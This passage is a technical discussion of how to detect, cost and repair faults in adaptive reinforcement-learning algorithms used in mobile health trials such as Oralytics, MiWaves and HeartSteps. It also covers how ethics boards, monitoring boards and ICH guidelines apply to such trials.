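The more test states a team watches, the more likely it is that at least one will leave its range by chance. *DARLING* (2026), which adds change detectors to a learning algorithm, bounds the total chance of a false alarm by adding up each detector's chance. With 16 test states and a 1 percent chance for each over the whole trial, the total is at most 16 percent. To keep the total under 5 percent, the team would have to widen each range until only about 0.3 percent of simulated trials left it. Wide ranges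 miss slow drift, and a range from an inaccurate twin can trigger an alarm when the policy is sound.

A policy that stays at one of its limits also deserves a look, but it is weak evidence of a fault. HeartSteps, the physical activity app, shows why. Its algorithm sent a suggestion with the minimum probability of 0.2 whenever it calculated a 50 percent chance or less that the suggestion would help. It used the maximum of 0.8 from 87.5 percent upwards. If suggestions had no effect at all and data were plentiful, the calculated chance would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. About half of users would then be at the lower limit at any given time, and one in eight at the upper limit. (This ignores an adjustment that HeartSteps made for delayed effects.)

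The team should check the estimated benefit and its uncertainty before deciding that a policy is stuck at a limit. A large, stable estimate justifies staying there. If many states that used to differ have all reached the same limit, the policy has stopped personalizing, and the team should find out why.

*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) deals with changes that do not show up in data collected under the current policy and can be detected only by deliberately testing other actions. For example, an algorithm that had stopped sending evening prompts could not discover that they had begun to help. Oralytics and MiWaves continually test every action by giving each a probability of at least 0.2.

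### Charting prediction errors

An algorithm with a reward model predicts the reward at each decision point, and the team can compare that prediction with the observed reward. The prediction has to come from a model that hasn't yet been trained on that reward, or the errors will look too small.

A *control chart*, a tool from factory quality control, plots these errors over time between limits that they seldom cross by chance. With 350 rewards a week, the weekly average error has a standard error of about 3.2 seconds, so limits at three standard errors lie almost 10 seconds from zero. If brushing settles 5 seconds below the prediction, the average has only a 7 percent chance of crossing the lower limit each week, so the team would wait 13 weeks on average for a crossing.

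A cumulative sum chart is better at finding small changes that last. Let z be the week's shortfall, in standard errors. The chart tracks

C = max(0, previous C + z − 0.5)

and the alarm goes off when C passes 4. A week of bad luck soon fades, but a lasting shortfall of 5 seconds adds about 1.1 every week, so the alarm takes four or five weeks on average. In a 43-week trial with no change at all, this chart would give a false alarm roughly 12 percent of the time.

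Weekly updates can hide a slow decline, because each new model predicts slightly lower rewards than the last. The team should also chart the errors of an old, unchanged model, such as the one from week eight.

Prediction errors can also cancel out. If the model predicts 75 seconds of brushing after a prompt and 65 without one, but people now brush for 70 seconds either way, prompts no longer increase brushing. The errors are −5 and +5, which average to zero if the policy prompts half the time. Separate charts for the two actions would show the change, though each would have only half the data.

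The same prediction errors also help compare groups, such as early and late recruits or people with different phones. In Oralytics, everyone in the same state gets the same probability, so a difference in probabilities between groups mostly reflects a difference in their states. Prediction errors can show whether the shared model fits one group badly. In the example of the forgetful participants, their rewards after prompts would be higher than the model predicts, and lower for the others. In MiWaves, each person has a personal adjustment, so the team can also directly compare the groups' probabilities in the same state.

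A team should choose its groups before the trial. If it tries 20 ways of dividing participants, it can expect about one of them to show a "significant" difference by chance.

A team can chart changes in people's states as well as rewards. Bui, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, detect shifts by estimating how likely each new state is, given the previous state and action. After a shift, a standard algorithm can keep choosing actions that used to be best. Their version lost less reward than the standard one on several tasks, including allocating COVID-19 patients to hospitals. In Oralytics, a team could check whether people still open the app on the day after a prompt as often as the model predicts.

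None of these charts can show that a proxy has failed, because a model can predict app openings accurately even as they become less related to salt.

### Estimating what another policy would have achieved

Suppose the current policy looks odd and the team wonders whether participants would have done better last month under an older one. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates one policy's results from data gathered under another. The simplest method, importance sampling, gives each reward the weight

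probability of the action under the old policy / probability under the policy that chose it

If the current policy prompts with probability 0.8 and the old one with 0.4, a reward after a prompt gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and a reward without a prompt gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. Take 1,000 decision points at which people brushed for an average of 75 seconds after the 800 prompts and 70 seconds at the other 200. The current policy's average is 74 seconds. The estimate for the old policy is

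(800 × 0.5 × 75 + 200 × 3 × 70) / 1,000 = 72 seconds

The current policy seems to be 2 seconds better, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.9 seconds, so the data can't show which policy is better. Off-policy evaluation doesn't get around the detection limit. In this example, the difference between the policies is the change in probability, 0.4, multiplied by the 5-second effect of a prompt, so a trial that can't measure the effect can't rank the policies either.

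Gazi and colleagues describe two alternatives to importance sampling. A model-based method predicts the reward for each action and averages the predictions under the other policy. Its estimates often vary less, but they are wrong if the model is wrong. A doubly robust method combines the model with the importance sampling weights, and its estimates are right in large samples if either the model or the weights are correct. If a trial has recorded its action-selection probabilities, the weights are known exactly, so the doubly robust method is usually the safer choice.

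All this concerns only the next reward. To estimate how a whole week of prompts affects people, the team has to multiply the weights for all 14 decision points. If the data come from a policy with p = 0.5 and the team wants to evaluate one with p = 0.8, a few participants get very large weights. The 790 participant-weeks in Oralytics would then provide about as much information as 11 weeks collected under the p = 0.8 policy. The method is therefore poor at detecting the slow harm from habituation, which is often the harm a team most wants to detect.

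An estimate from last month's data describes conditions last month, which may have changed since. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* discusses methods for handling such changes, including a statistical test of whether conditions changed within a stored dataset. For a trial that is still running, recent data are the safest guide, but there are fewer of them. For example, four weeks of Oralytics at its peak would give 1,400 decision points, and the estimated effect of a prompt would have a standard error of at least 3.2 seconds.

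Off-policy evaluation needs some planning before launch. *reBandit* (2024), which introduced the MiWaves algorithm, lists it as a design requirement. The limits on the action-selection probabilities help to meet this requirement.

### Keeping one group on a fixed probability

Unlike Oralytics and MiWaves, LowSalt4Life 2 randomly assigned about 100 participants at two months to stay on the fixed probability of 0.8. Changes in the season, the app or the local shops should therefore affect them and the learning group about equally.

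The comparison is most useful together with a measure of health. The table shows what the team would probably see in each case if notifications do help people choose low-salt food.

| What has happened | App openings, learning group | App openings, fixed group | Low-salt choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy has followed noise and sends too few notifications | Fall | Steady | Lower in the learning group |
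| Participants have tired of notifications | Fall | Fall, perhaps faster | Fall in both groups |
| Participants no longer need the app | Fall | Fall | Steady or rising in both |
| A software update has stopped recording app openings | Fall suddenly | Fall suddenly | Steady in both at first |

Without the last column, the team could not tell tired participants from successful ones. The fixed group also lets the team track the effect of a notification from month to month without the policy interfering, because its participants keep receiving notifications at the same rate.

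The comparison takes a long time. Over the last four months, 100 people making three visits a week produce about 5,000 visits. If participants open the app at 30 percent of visits and one person's visits are moderately correlated (0.1), the difference between the groups has to reach 4 or 5 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Halfway through, it would have to be larger. People in the fixed group also go without any benefit of personalization, so the size of that group is partly an ethical decision.

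In HeartSteps, each user received suggestions with a fixed probability of 0.25 for a week before the algorithm took over. That week provides a baseline for each person, but later differences from it could reflect either a change in the policy or the passing of time.

### What HeartSteps learned

Once a trial has ended, the team can use a *resampling test* to check whether the apparent learning was real. They simulate each participant as if the action had no effect, run the same algorithm on the simulated participants many times, and count how often chance produces a pattern as striking as the one in the trial.

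*Did we personalize?* applied this test to HeartSteps, where the algorithm learned about each user separately. The researchers called a user "interesting" if the algorithm had forecast a benefit from sending a suggestion at least 90 percent of the time or at most 10 percent. Of the 63 users with enough data, 18 qualified, which is more than a quarter. About 20 percent of the 500 no-effect reruns produced a count at least as extreme, so the result is weak evidence of personalization.

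Splitting the count by direction changed the result. The algorithm had consistently forecast a benefit for 17 of the 18 users, more than in any rerun. It had consistently forecast no benefit for only one, fewer than in any rerun. Chance tends to produce users for whom suggestions seem useless, which the combined count had hidden. When the researchers examined the 18 users individually, they found that 13 had patterns unlikely to arise by chance.

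The test also helped assess the state variables. The forecasts consistently depended on how variable recent activity had been for 39 of 60 users, far more users than in any rerun. Location gave a similar result, though only 12 users had enough data. The result for recent engagement with the app, which the designers had expected to matter, was no stronger than chance would produce. A team planning the next trial could drop that variable or define it differently.

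The researchers present the analysis as exploratory. It is limited as a test for drift because the simulated users follow the same kind of reward model as the algorithm, with effects that never change. If real users tired of suggestions, the reruns would not include that. The test also checks only whether the random choice of actions could have produced the pattern, so a policy that had learned to increase a useless proxy would pass.

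### What Oralytics learned

Trella and colleagues used the same approach for the Oralytics trial. For each of 16 states, they divided the estimated benefit of a prompt by the estimate's uncertainty and tracked the result across weekly updates. They then re-ran the trial 500 times for each state in a simulation in which prompts had no benefit in that state.

They describe three states in detail. The evidence of learning was good in the first two. One was an evening state with poor brushing, where prompts helped, and the other was a morning state with nearly ideal brushing, where prompts did not help. In both, the real estimates moved away from the simulated ones as the trial went on.

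The third state covered mornings for people who had brushed poorly, had received prompts at 45 percent of recent decision points and hadn't opened the app. The estimated benefit of prompts rose over the trial, but probably by chance, because simulations in which prompts had no effect produced almost the same curve. Someone watching only the dashboard could have mistaken the rise for learning.

These findings call for some caution. All 16 states share the same five coefficients, so the findings for different states are not independent, and with 16 comparisons one might stand out by luck. The simulation also sets the average effect in a state to zero and then replaces any negative effect with zero, so a prompt can never reduce brushing. If the effect were +10 at weekends and −4 on weekdays, in the simulator's units, the average would be zero before the replacement and about +3 after it. A simulation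 meant to have no effect may therefore include a small benefit. This strengthens the evidence that prompts helped in the first state and somewhat weakens the evidence that they didn't help in the second.

The simulation allows for some drift because it includes how long each participant had been in the trial. On balance, it seems likely that the algorithm learned something real about when prompts help. The trial's planned main analysis still has to test whether participants brushed better as a result.

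## What a late fix costs and when to repair

A learning algorithm keeps making decisions while a team looks for a fault and fixes it. The number of decision points affected is

N × d × (detection delay + repair delay + policy delay)

where N is the number of participants exposed to the fault and d is the number of decision points each has per day. The policy delay is any further time for which a policy trained on bad data stays in use after the repair.

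### What one day costs

Oralytics recruited about five people every two weeks, and each stayed for ten weeks, so about 25 were active at once. In their account of the trial, Trella and colleagues also write that all 79 people enrolled over about 20 weeks, which would put nearly 40 in the trial at the same time. But two outages of the algorithm's service affected 23 and 24 people, so 25 is probably the better figure.

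The MiWaves trial ran from March to May 2024, and each of its 122 participants took part for 30 days. Their participation was staggered, so an average of about 40 were active each day. If all had taken part at the same time, each day would have accounted for a thirtieth of the trial's participant-days.

| | Active participants | Decision points a day | Decision points in the trial | Share affected by one day's fault |
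|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | 25 | 50 | 11,060 | 0.45% |
| MiWaves, if everyone was active | 122 | 244 | 7,320 | 3.3% |
| MiWaves, on an average day | 40 | 80 | 7,320 | 1.1% |

A short trial that enrols everyone at once therefore needs faster repairs than one that recruits slowly. These figures assume a fault that affects every participant. The Oralytics request limit cut off one person's data for six days, which affected only 0.1 percent of the trial.

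Most of the published repairs were finished within two business days after the fault was discovered. The published accounts mostly omit how long each fault had gone unnoticed.

Detection can take much longer than repair. If prompts in Oralytics suddenly stopped adding 10 seconds of brushing, the team would need at least 23 days of new data (1,150 decision points, a tenth of the trial) to detect the change. Saving a day on the repair would therefore make little difference.

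### How soon bad data reach the policy

Some faults corrupt the data without affecting current decisions. For example, if the system starts storing rewards in the wrong unit, participants are unaffected until an update uses those rewards. How long the team has to repair the fault depends on the update schedule.

In the table, the fault starts on a Monday morning, after that day's update. We assume that the team corrects the stored data on the day of the repair and then waits for the next scheduled update.

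| Day of the repair | Days under a bad policy, weekly updates on Sunday | Days under a bad policy, daily updates at 4 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 0 | 2 |
| Saturday | 0 | 5 |
| The following Tuesday | 7 | 8 |

With weekly updates, the team has almost a week to find this fault before it does harm. If the team doesn't find it in time, the bad policy stays for seven days unless somebody withdraws it. With daily updates, the team has less than a day to find the fault, but the policy recovers by the morning after the repair.

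In the last row, the total delay is 13 days in Oralytics, with weekly updates (eight days until the repair and five more until Sunday), and nine days in MiWaves, with daily updates. The delay covers 650 decision points in Oralytics, or 6 percent of the trial, and 720 in MiWaves with 40 people active, or 10 percent. If the team goes back to an earlier policy on the day of the repair, the time under a bad policy falls from seven days to two in Oralytics, but only from eight to seven in MiWaves.

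In LowSalt4Life 2, Gonzalez and colleagues scheduled each person's updates from the date they joined, so the updates fell on different days for different people. If about 100 people had joined evenly over a year, somebody's update would have run roughly every two days. A week of bad data would have reached only three or four people's policies, but each of those people could have kept the bad policy for two months, or about 25 visits to a shop or restaurant.

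Bad data also do more damage early in a trial. Six weeks into a trial that recruits like Oralytics, the table holds about 840 rows, and a three-day fault affects 90 of them, or 11 percent. By week 30 the table holds about 9,100 rows, and a fault of the same length affects less than 2 percent. A team with limited staff time should spend more of it on the first two months.

### What a clean refit repairs

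Oralytics and MiWaves recalculated the policy from all the data collected so far at every update, so one update on corrected data removes the fault from the policy. An algorithm that only adjusts its last policy with the newest data would carry the error forward. Its team would have to go back to the last policy from before the fault and rerun every update since.

MiWaves had one exception, because it re-estimated the noise in the data and the differences between participants only on Sundays. If bad data had entered those estimates and the team had corrected the data on Tuesday, every policy from Wednesday until the next Sunday would have combined correct rewards with a wrong noise estimate. In such a system, the team has to rerun the weekly calculation as part of the repair.

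A refit cannot change the decisions that participants have already received. If a bad policy sent someone 11 prompts in a week instead of 3, that person may have started to ignore the app. The data from that week are still useful. The brushing times are real, and if the system recorded the probabilities it used, the later analysis can weight those decisions correctly.

A team shouldn't send extra prompts after the repair to make up for missed ones. The extra prompts would be a treatment that no policy selected, and because they would be sent with a probability of 1, they couldn't help to measure the effect of prompting.

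### What failures cost the analysis

In *Monitoring Fidelity*, Trella and colleagues warn that a late repair can leave a trial with too little data for its later analyses. How much data is lost depends heavily on whether anyone recorded the failure.

Suppose that prompts fail to arrive at a share f of decision points. If the team knows which ones, the analyst can exclude them. The estimated effect is still correct, but it rests on fewer data, and the trial needs

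1 / (1 − f)

times as many decision points to keep its planned power. With f at 10 percent, that is 1/0.9, or 11 percent more.

If nobody records the failure, the log lists prompts that never reached a phone. These had no effect, so the average effect of a "prompt" shrinks by 10 percent. The amount of data a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the effect, so it now needs

1 / (1 − f)²

times as many decision points. This is 1/0.81, or 23 percent more.

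| Share of decision points that fail | Extra data needed, recorded and excluded | Extra data needed, unrecorded | Power without extra data, recorded | Power without extra data, unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 80% | 79% |
| 3% | 3% | 6% | 79% | 78% |
| 5% | 5% | 11% | 78% | 76% |
| 10% | 11% | 23% | 76% | 71% |
| 20% | 25% | 56% | 71% | 61% |

The last two columns are for a trial planned with 80 percent power. For small shares, an unrecorded failure does about twice as much damage as a recorded one. Unrecorded swaps between participants do similar damage, because the analyst can learn nothing about the action in the log from one chosen for somebody else.

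The analyst has to exclude every decision point in the affected period, including those at which the algorithm selected no prompt. Suppose an outage covers 10 percent of decision points, and people happen to brush for 40 seconds during it and 70 seconds at other times. If the analyst drops only the lost prompts, the average is 70 seconds with a prompt and 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 40 = 67 seconds without one. Prompts then appear to add 3 seconds of brushing even if they have no effect.

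Extra data restore the power of a trial with unrecorded failures, but the estimated effect remains 10 percent too small. If failures differ between the groups being compared, the estimate can be either too small or too large. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* describes the same problem in trials where people in one group receive the other group's treatment. The effect looks smaller if this happens equally in both groups, but may look smaller or larger if it happens unequally, which the paper describes as more likely. A bigger sample is not enough to solve the problem in either case.

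A trial team can plan for some loss of statistical power. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* deals with participants who don't follow their assigned treatment or who change it. It advises teams to enlarge the planned sample according to realistic forecasts of how often this will happen, since they can rarely regain lost power afterwards. If they can't forecast the rate, they can check it partway through the trial and raise the recruitment target. A team could treat undelivered prompts the same way, using the failure rate from its pilot.

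### The published incident counts

The 2026 monitoring paper and its supplement give totals for Oralytics and MiWaves, but the numbers count different things.

| | Oralytics | MiWaves |
|---|---|---|
| Red failures | 0 | 3 |
| Yellow failures | 15 | 1 in the supplement's totals |
| Phones used a stored schedule | 4 times, 94 "participants" | Not available |
| System chose actions with probability 0.5 | 3 times, 7 participants | 2 times, 37 participants |
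| Algorithm left data out of an update | 8 times, 8 "participants" | No count, but under 3% of decision points |

The 15 yellow failures in Oralytics were seven separate incidents. The dated table from Trella and colleagues has one row for each day of each incident, so a six-day failure appears six times. This explains why the main text of the monitoring paper mentions two crashes of the algorithm while the supplement lists four. The total number of participants affected by outages is 94, in a trial of 79, because it counts people again on each day of an outage. Similarly, the eight participants whose data the algorithm left out were two people counted repeatedly.

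The MiWaves figures are harder to reconcile. In the main text, Trella and colleagues write that three yellow failures triggered fallbacks when the algorithm crashed or didn't respond. The supplement's totals include only one yellow failure, a mismatch between two lists of participants, but its list of fallbacks contains two failures to compute an action. Perhaps the mismatch disrupted two decision points on the first day, so that one incident caused two fallbacks, but that wouldn't explain the three in the main text. Three yellow problems are also described elsewhere in the supplement, but two of them, the missing data after travel and the time-of-day error, weren't crashes.

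The three red failures were probably the two memory shortages that crashed the system and the later memory alarm that went off before a crash. In the main text, a memory crash during an update is rated green, so the same kind of event appears at two severity levels.

The failure totals of 15 for Oralytics and 4 for MiWaves don't show that MiWaves was more reliable, because the first counts days and the second seems to count incidents. Decision points are a better unit. The daily rows for Oralytics add up to 109 participant-days, or about 218 decision points, which is 2 percent of the trial. The fallbacks gave most of these a usable action with a known probability, so the loss to the analysis was even smaller.

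By contrast, the engineering fault that spoiled seven participants' data removed 980 decision points. Replacing them would have required almost 10 percent more data from the remaining 72 people. This loss was more than four times as large as all the yellow failures together, and the totals don't include it.

For each incident, a team should publish when it began, when somebody noticed it, when the repair took effect, and how many different people and decision points the incident affected. Readers could then calculate the effect of the delay.

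### Four ways to respond

Before choosing a repair, the team should stop the damage from spreading, for example by switching to a fallback or withdrawing the latest policy. It then has four options.

| Response | When to choose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repair immediately | Participants are getting the wrong treatment, or the system is losing data that nobody can recover | Swapped actions, blank schedules |
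| Repair before the next update | Current decisions are sound, and the team can correct the stored data | Rewards stored in the wrong unit |
| Pause learning | The team can't correct or isolate the bad data before the next update, but the last valid policy is safe | An unexplained fault in many rows |
| Leave the fault alone | It is rare, stable and recorded, doesn't affect later decisions, and would be risky or slow to repair | Missing MiWaves data after travel |

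The team should start at the top of the table and take the first response that fits. If none fits, the fault needs immediate repair. In the first case, a working fallback can give the team more time, but only for as long as the team has judged it acceptable.

Pausing learning usually does little harm. The system keeps collecting data, and the next successful update uses all of it, so participants lose only the improvement they would have had in the meantime. That loss is larger early in the trial. In week six of a trial like Oralytics, one more weekly update adds 210 rows to 630 and reduces the uncertainty in the estimated effect by about 13 percent. In week 30, it adds 350 rows to about 8,750 and reduces the uncertainty by about 2 percent.

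A team that rarely updates its policy should postpone an update instead of skipping it. In LowSalt4Life 2, a three-day postponement would affect one or two visits per participant, while a skipped update would leave the old policy in place for two more months.

An algorithm with several parts may not need a complete pause. For the forthcoming ADAPT trial on physical activity, *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* describes rules that keep the most recent validated component when a weekly update fails. This preserves more of the learning, but the system may then combine parts fitted to data from different weeks. The team should test these combinations before launch.

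### The fault that MiWaves left alone

The MiWaves team left one fault in place, the missing data after travel, because it affected fewer than 3 percent of decision points. Each instance of missing data affected only one decision point, but the fault also caused a time-of-day error that affected later decisions, and the team repaired that error.

Excluding 3 percent of decision points means the trial needs about 3 percent more data. The excluded points all involve travel, so they aren't a random sample. But even if messages had no effect on people who were travelling, excluding these points would overstate the average effect by only about 3 percent.

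A trial team can roughly judge whether to delay a repair by comparing how many decision points the fault and the repair would each affect on average. If left alone, the fault would affect f × L more decision points, where f is its rate and L is the number of decision points left in the trial. The repair would affect q × n, where q is the chance that it adds a new fault and n is the number of decision points the new fault would affect before someone fixed it.

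Halfway through MiWaves, 3,660 decision points remained, so leaving a 3 percent fault in place would have affected about 110 more. Suppose a repair had a 10 percent chance of introducing a new fault for all 40 active participants, who together have 80 decision points a day. If the team found and fixed the new fault in two days, the expected number of affected decision points would be 16, and the repair would be worth making. If the new fault lasted two weeks, the expected number would be 112, about the same as leaving the old fault alone. An unrecorded failure harms the analysis about twice as much as a recorded one, so the break-even point would be closer to one week if the new fault went unrecorded.

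The MiWaves decision was therefore reasonable, but not obviously right for the whole trial. Whether it was right depends on how many participants had yet to join and how well the team could have tested a repair. A fault this small is seldom worth repairing near the end of a trial.

A team that decides to leave a fault alone should set a limit for reconsidering. It could, for example, agree to reconsider if the fault affects more than 5 percent of decision points or appears in people who haven't travelled. Someone then has to keep counting the affected decision points and checking whether the people involved had travelled.

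### How a repair can make things worse

Ghosh and colleagues give the example of partly tested code that accidentally gets into a running trial and skips prompts whenever recent sensor data are missing. Nobody sees an error, and if the logs don't show the version change, analysts can't work out why the algorithm behaved as it did.

A hurried repair can introduce a new fault. Whether another day of testing is worth the delay depends on how long that fault would last. Suppose one more day lowers the chance of a new fault from 20 to 5 percent. If the new fault would affect the same people and last D days, testing prevents 0.15 × D days of failure on average, which exceeds the one-day delay when D is more than about seven. The wait isn't justified for a fault that would set off an alarm within hours, but it probably is for one that would silently change probabilities. A good fallback strengthens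 the case for testing because it reduces the harm from each day of waiting.

A repair may also change the treatment that the trial is supposed to test. Adding memory or sending the correct time of day doesn't change it, but increasing the penalty for frequent prompts or adding a state variable does, even if the team considers it a fix. If it's unclear whether a repair changes the treatment, the team should get approval before releasing it.

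The replay test can reveal unintended changes caused by the repair. Under the repaired code, decisions from before the fault should keep their original probabilities, and decisions made during the fault should have different probabilities only where the fault affected them. For instance, if the repair corrects the time of day, the probability for a decision that already used the right time should not change.

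The release time also affects how soon new code is used. In Oralytics, a repair released on a Monday, after the schedules had gone out, would leave almost a day before the next schedules and six days before the next update. A release on Saturday evening would put new code into both the schedules and the update within hours, when few people were working. After any release, the team should keep the previous version ready and compare the number of delivered prompts with the number expected.

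Finally, getting a system running again doesn't necessarily fix the underlying fault. Each time the Oralytics algorithm lost the connection to its database, the developers restarted the database and watched it for a week. The failure came back after 18 days and again after another 96, and the team hadn't found the cause by the time it published its account.

A week without a failure is weak evidence that the fault has been fixed. The trial had three failures in about 43 weeks, so if failures occur at random, any given week has a 93 percent chance of passing without one even if nobody has fixed anything. It would take about 43 weeks, the length of the whole trial, for the chance of seeing no failures to fall to 5 percent. The team could reasonably carry on without knowing the cause, since the three failures affected only seven people and a fallback covered each of them. It should still have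 listed the fault as open, because the restart ended the latest failure but was not known to have removed the cause.

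## Outside oversight, from phone prompts to drug doses

A team that leaves a fault in place, or continues without knowing its cause, takes a risk on behalf of its participants. Two outside groups normally check such decisions. An *ethics board* (in the US, an institutional review board) approves the protocol and the consent procedure before anyone enrols. A *data and safety monitoring board* is a small group of independent clinicians and statisticians. It reviews the results as they accumulate, often including results withheld from the researchers, and recommends whether the trial should continue.

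Both groups review trials infrequently. US ethics boards review most riskier studies once a year, and many low-risk studies need no yearly review. Monitoring boards often meet about every six months, and a low-risk trial may not have a monitoring board. The whole MiWaves trial could have started and finished between two such meetings, and Oralytics would have gone through 26 weekly updates. If a fault began at a random time and only a six-monthly meeting could reveal it, the average wait would be three months, which is longer than any participant spent in either trial.

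A monitoring board can't meet every morning after a 4 a.m. update, so adding meetings wouldn't help much. Trella and colleagues treat these boards as a well-established safeguard that is no longer enough for learning algorithms, and they recommend adding real-time monitoring. The boards can still decide in advance which rules the software and staff will apply between meetings.

This advance work is worthwhile because US ethics rules require researchers to get approval before they change an approved study, unless the change is necessary to remove an immediate hazard to participants. Adding a penalty to the reward counts as a change, while a weekly update that follows the approved procedure does not. If the protocol already describes a fallback, staff can start it at once without arguing that there was an emergency.

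### What to put before the boards

The table gives examples of what a team could ask its boards to approve. The numbers are only illustrations, and clinicians would have to set the real ones for insulin.

| | Phone prompts | Insulin doses |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted updates | Weekly refit of the registered model, with probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8 | Changes of up to 10 percent per update, within a range that a doctor sets for each patient |
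| When to stop for one person | The person asks, or gets 13 prompts in a week | One severe episode of low blood sugar |
| When to stop for everyone | Prompts keep reaching the wrong people | Two severe episodes that reviewers link to the algorithm |
| Fallback | Stored schedule, with a review after two days | The doctor's own dosing plan, with a call to the patient the same hour |
| Who may halt the algorithm | The staff member on duty | The patient, any treating clinician or the staff member on duty |
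| Who may restart it | The lead researcher, after a replay test | The lead clinician, after the monitoring board's chair agrees |
| Protocol deviation | An update outside the schedule, or a fallback that outlasts its limit | The same, plus any dose outside the patient's range |

One person should be able to order a halt, but a restart should require at least two, since a needless halt usually does less harm than a hasty restart. The protocol must also specify whether a halt means pausing learning and leaving the current policy in place, or withdrawing the policy altogether, so that a person on duty at night doesn't have to work it out.

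Protocol deviations need a narrow definition. Gonzalez and colleagues required updates to run without any maintenance outside the LowSalt4Life 2 protocol, which gives a clear test of whether something is a deviation, namely whether somebody has to do something the protocol doesn't describe. A fallback that runs as planned belongs in the log. If such fallbacks counted as deviations, the Oralytics board would have received many reports of the system doing what the board had approved, and could have missed a serious one.

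### Reporting standards

Two checklists from 2020 list what researchers should include in protocols and reports for trials of AI interventions. Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues published SPIRIT-AI, for protocols, in *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues published CONSORT-AI, for reports of finished trials, in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. Both extend general checklists that their maintainers revised in 2025.

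Under both, researchers state which version of the algorithm the trial uses, how it gets its data, how the team handles poor or missing data, and how people use the output. A protocol should also include plans for finding and analysing performance errors, or explain why it has none. These rules concern disclosure, so a team can satisfy them by clearly describing a weak safeguard.

The checklist item about the version doesn't fit an algorithm whose policy keeps changing. A team could meet it by naming the version of the learning procedure in the protocol and publishing a dated list of all its saved policies with the results. Neither checklist sets a standard for how quickly the team must notice a bad policy.

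### ICH E6(R3) on running a trial

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) brings together drug regulators and industry to write common guidelines. Its E6(R3) is the current edition of Good Clinical Practice, the main international guideline on running trials of medicines. The ICH approved the principles and first annex on January 6, 2025 (ICH, 2025). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published them that September, but FDA guidance isn't legally binding, as Bieze (2025) notes in *FDA Publishes ICH E6(R3)*.

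A second annex covers trials with decentralised elements, such as participants taking part from home. All three phone trials have such elements. According to Clinical Leader's *Proportionate Oversight, Provable Data*, ICH adopted the annex in June 2026, Canada has applied it since November 4, and the EU will apply it from January 15, 2027. The US and UK regulators had announced no dates by early December, so an international team may have to follow different versions in different countries for a while.

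Several parts of E6(R3) bear on a learning algorithm. According to Bregnhoj (2025), in *Data Governance*, E6(R3)'s data section covers processes including randomisation, dose adjustments, blinding, computerised systems and the work of monitoring committees. The FDA Group, a consultancy, says that the *sponsor*, the organisation responsible for the trial, must set tolerance limits in advance and have procedures for deviations that may point to a wider problem. For Oralytics, such limits could include the number of prompts a week and the share of decision points with missing data.

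The sponsor also stays accountable for work it outsources. A team like the one behind Oralytics couldn't simply blame the toothbrush company for lost data. But the guideline lets the sponsor decide how closely to watch each supplier. Clinical Leader gives the example of a sponsor that reviews a high-risk supplier's performance every month, which is as long as a participant's entire stay in MiWaves.

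E6(R3) doesn't set out how to approve a policy that didn't exist at launch or how many minutes an alarm may take to reach someone, so a team following it has to write both rules itself.

### ICH E20 on adaptive designs

E20 is closer to the subject because it covers trials that change as data arrive. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) contains the draft that ICH endorsed on June 25, 2025, for consultation. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* lists the second annex of E6(R3) as the final guideline adopted in June 2026, not E20. ICH scheduled its next assembly for November 17 and 18, so a team should check for a newer version before relying on the draft.

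The draft defines an adaptive design as one that allows changes planned in the protocol before the trial starts. A registered learning procedure arguably meets that definition, even though nobody knows which policies it will produce. But the draft focuses on *confirmatory* trials, which are late-stage tests of whether a treatment works. It also excludes routine monitoring of data quality, so it does not help with most of the failures in Oralytics and MiWaves.

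Its nearest match is *response-adaptive randomisation*, in which new patients are more likely to get the treatment that has done better so far. The main statistical worry is a trend over time. For example, a new drug might be no better than the old one, but general care improves during the trial, so the recovery rate on both drugs is 40 percent for the first 100 patients and 60 percent for the next 100. If the first 100 split evenly between the drugs and 80 of the next 100 get the new one, 68 of 130 patients recover on the new drug (52 percent) and 32 of 70 on the old one (46 percent). The new drug looks better only because a larger share of its patients joined after care improved.

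One remedy in the draft is to change the probabilities at only one or a few points in the trial and combine the evidence from each stage using weights fixed in advance. LowSalt4Life 2 is fairly close to this because it has two updates per person, though people reached them on different dates, but MiWaves is not because it updates daily. Weighting by recorded action-selection probabilities can also remove the false effect in this example, but the draft doesn't cover algorithms that make hundreds of decisions for the same person.

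The draft also recommends many more simulated trials than the phone teams ran. It suggests that a team may need 100,000 or more per scenario to estimate the chance of a false positive result. If the true chance is 5 percent, the estimate has a standard error of about 1 percentage point with 500 simulations and 0.07 percentage points with 100,000. A team could not run that many simulations of a model that takes two weeks to simulate once, which is another reason to prefer a simple update.

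Drug companies have objected to a different demand, that sponsors do more to justify an adaptive design than an ordinary one (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). The extra work seems reasonable for a learning algorithm, since more can go wrong.

### Who may look at the policy

The draft's advice on secrecy conflicts with how the phone teams worked. FDA strongly recommends that only the monitoring board and a separate group of statisticians see interim results for each treatment. Changes in the allocation probabilities can also reveal which treatment is ahead, so the sponsor should limit what people can infer from them.

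In a learning trial, the policy is an interim result. An Oralytics developer who saw a probability near 0.8 of sending a prompt knew that the algorithm's estimates favored prompts. This did little harm in a trial of reminders, but in a blinded drug trial, a developer checking an update could find out which drug was doing better and, even without meaning to, handle later problems differently.

Software can still run the checks, showing the developers only whether each test passed and sending the estimates to the independent statisticians. The statisticians can then investigate any failure that the developers can't diagnose without seeing the estimates. The draft already calls for a board with at least one statistician who knows the methods, and for a written charter covering the board's reports, meetings and procedures. For a learning trial, the charter should also include a phone number for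 urgent decisions and the minimum number of members needed to make them.

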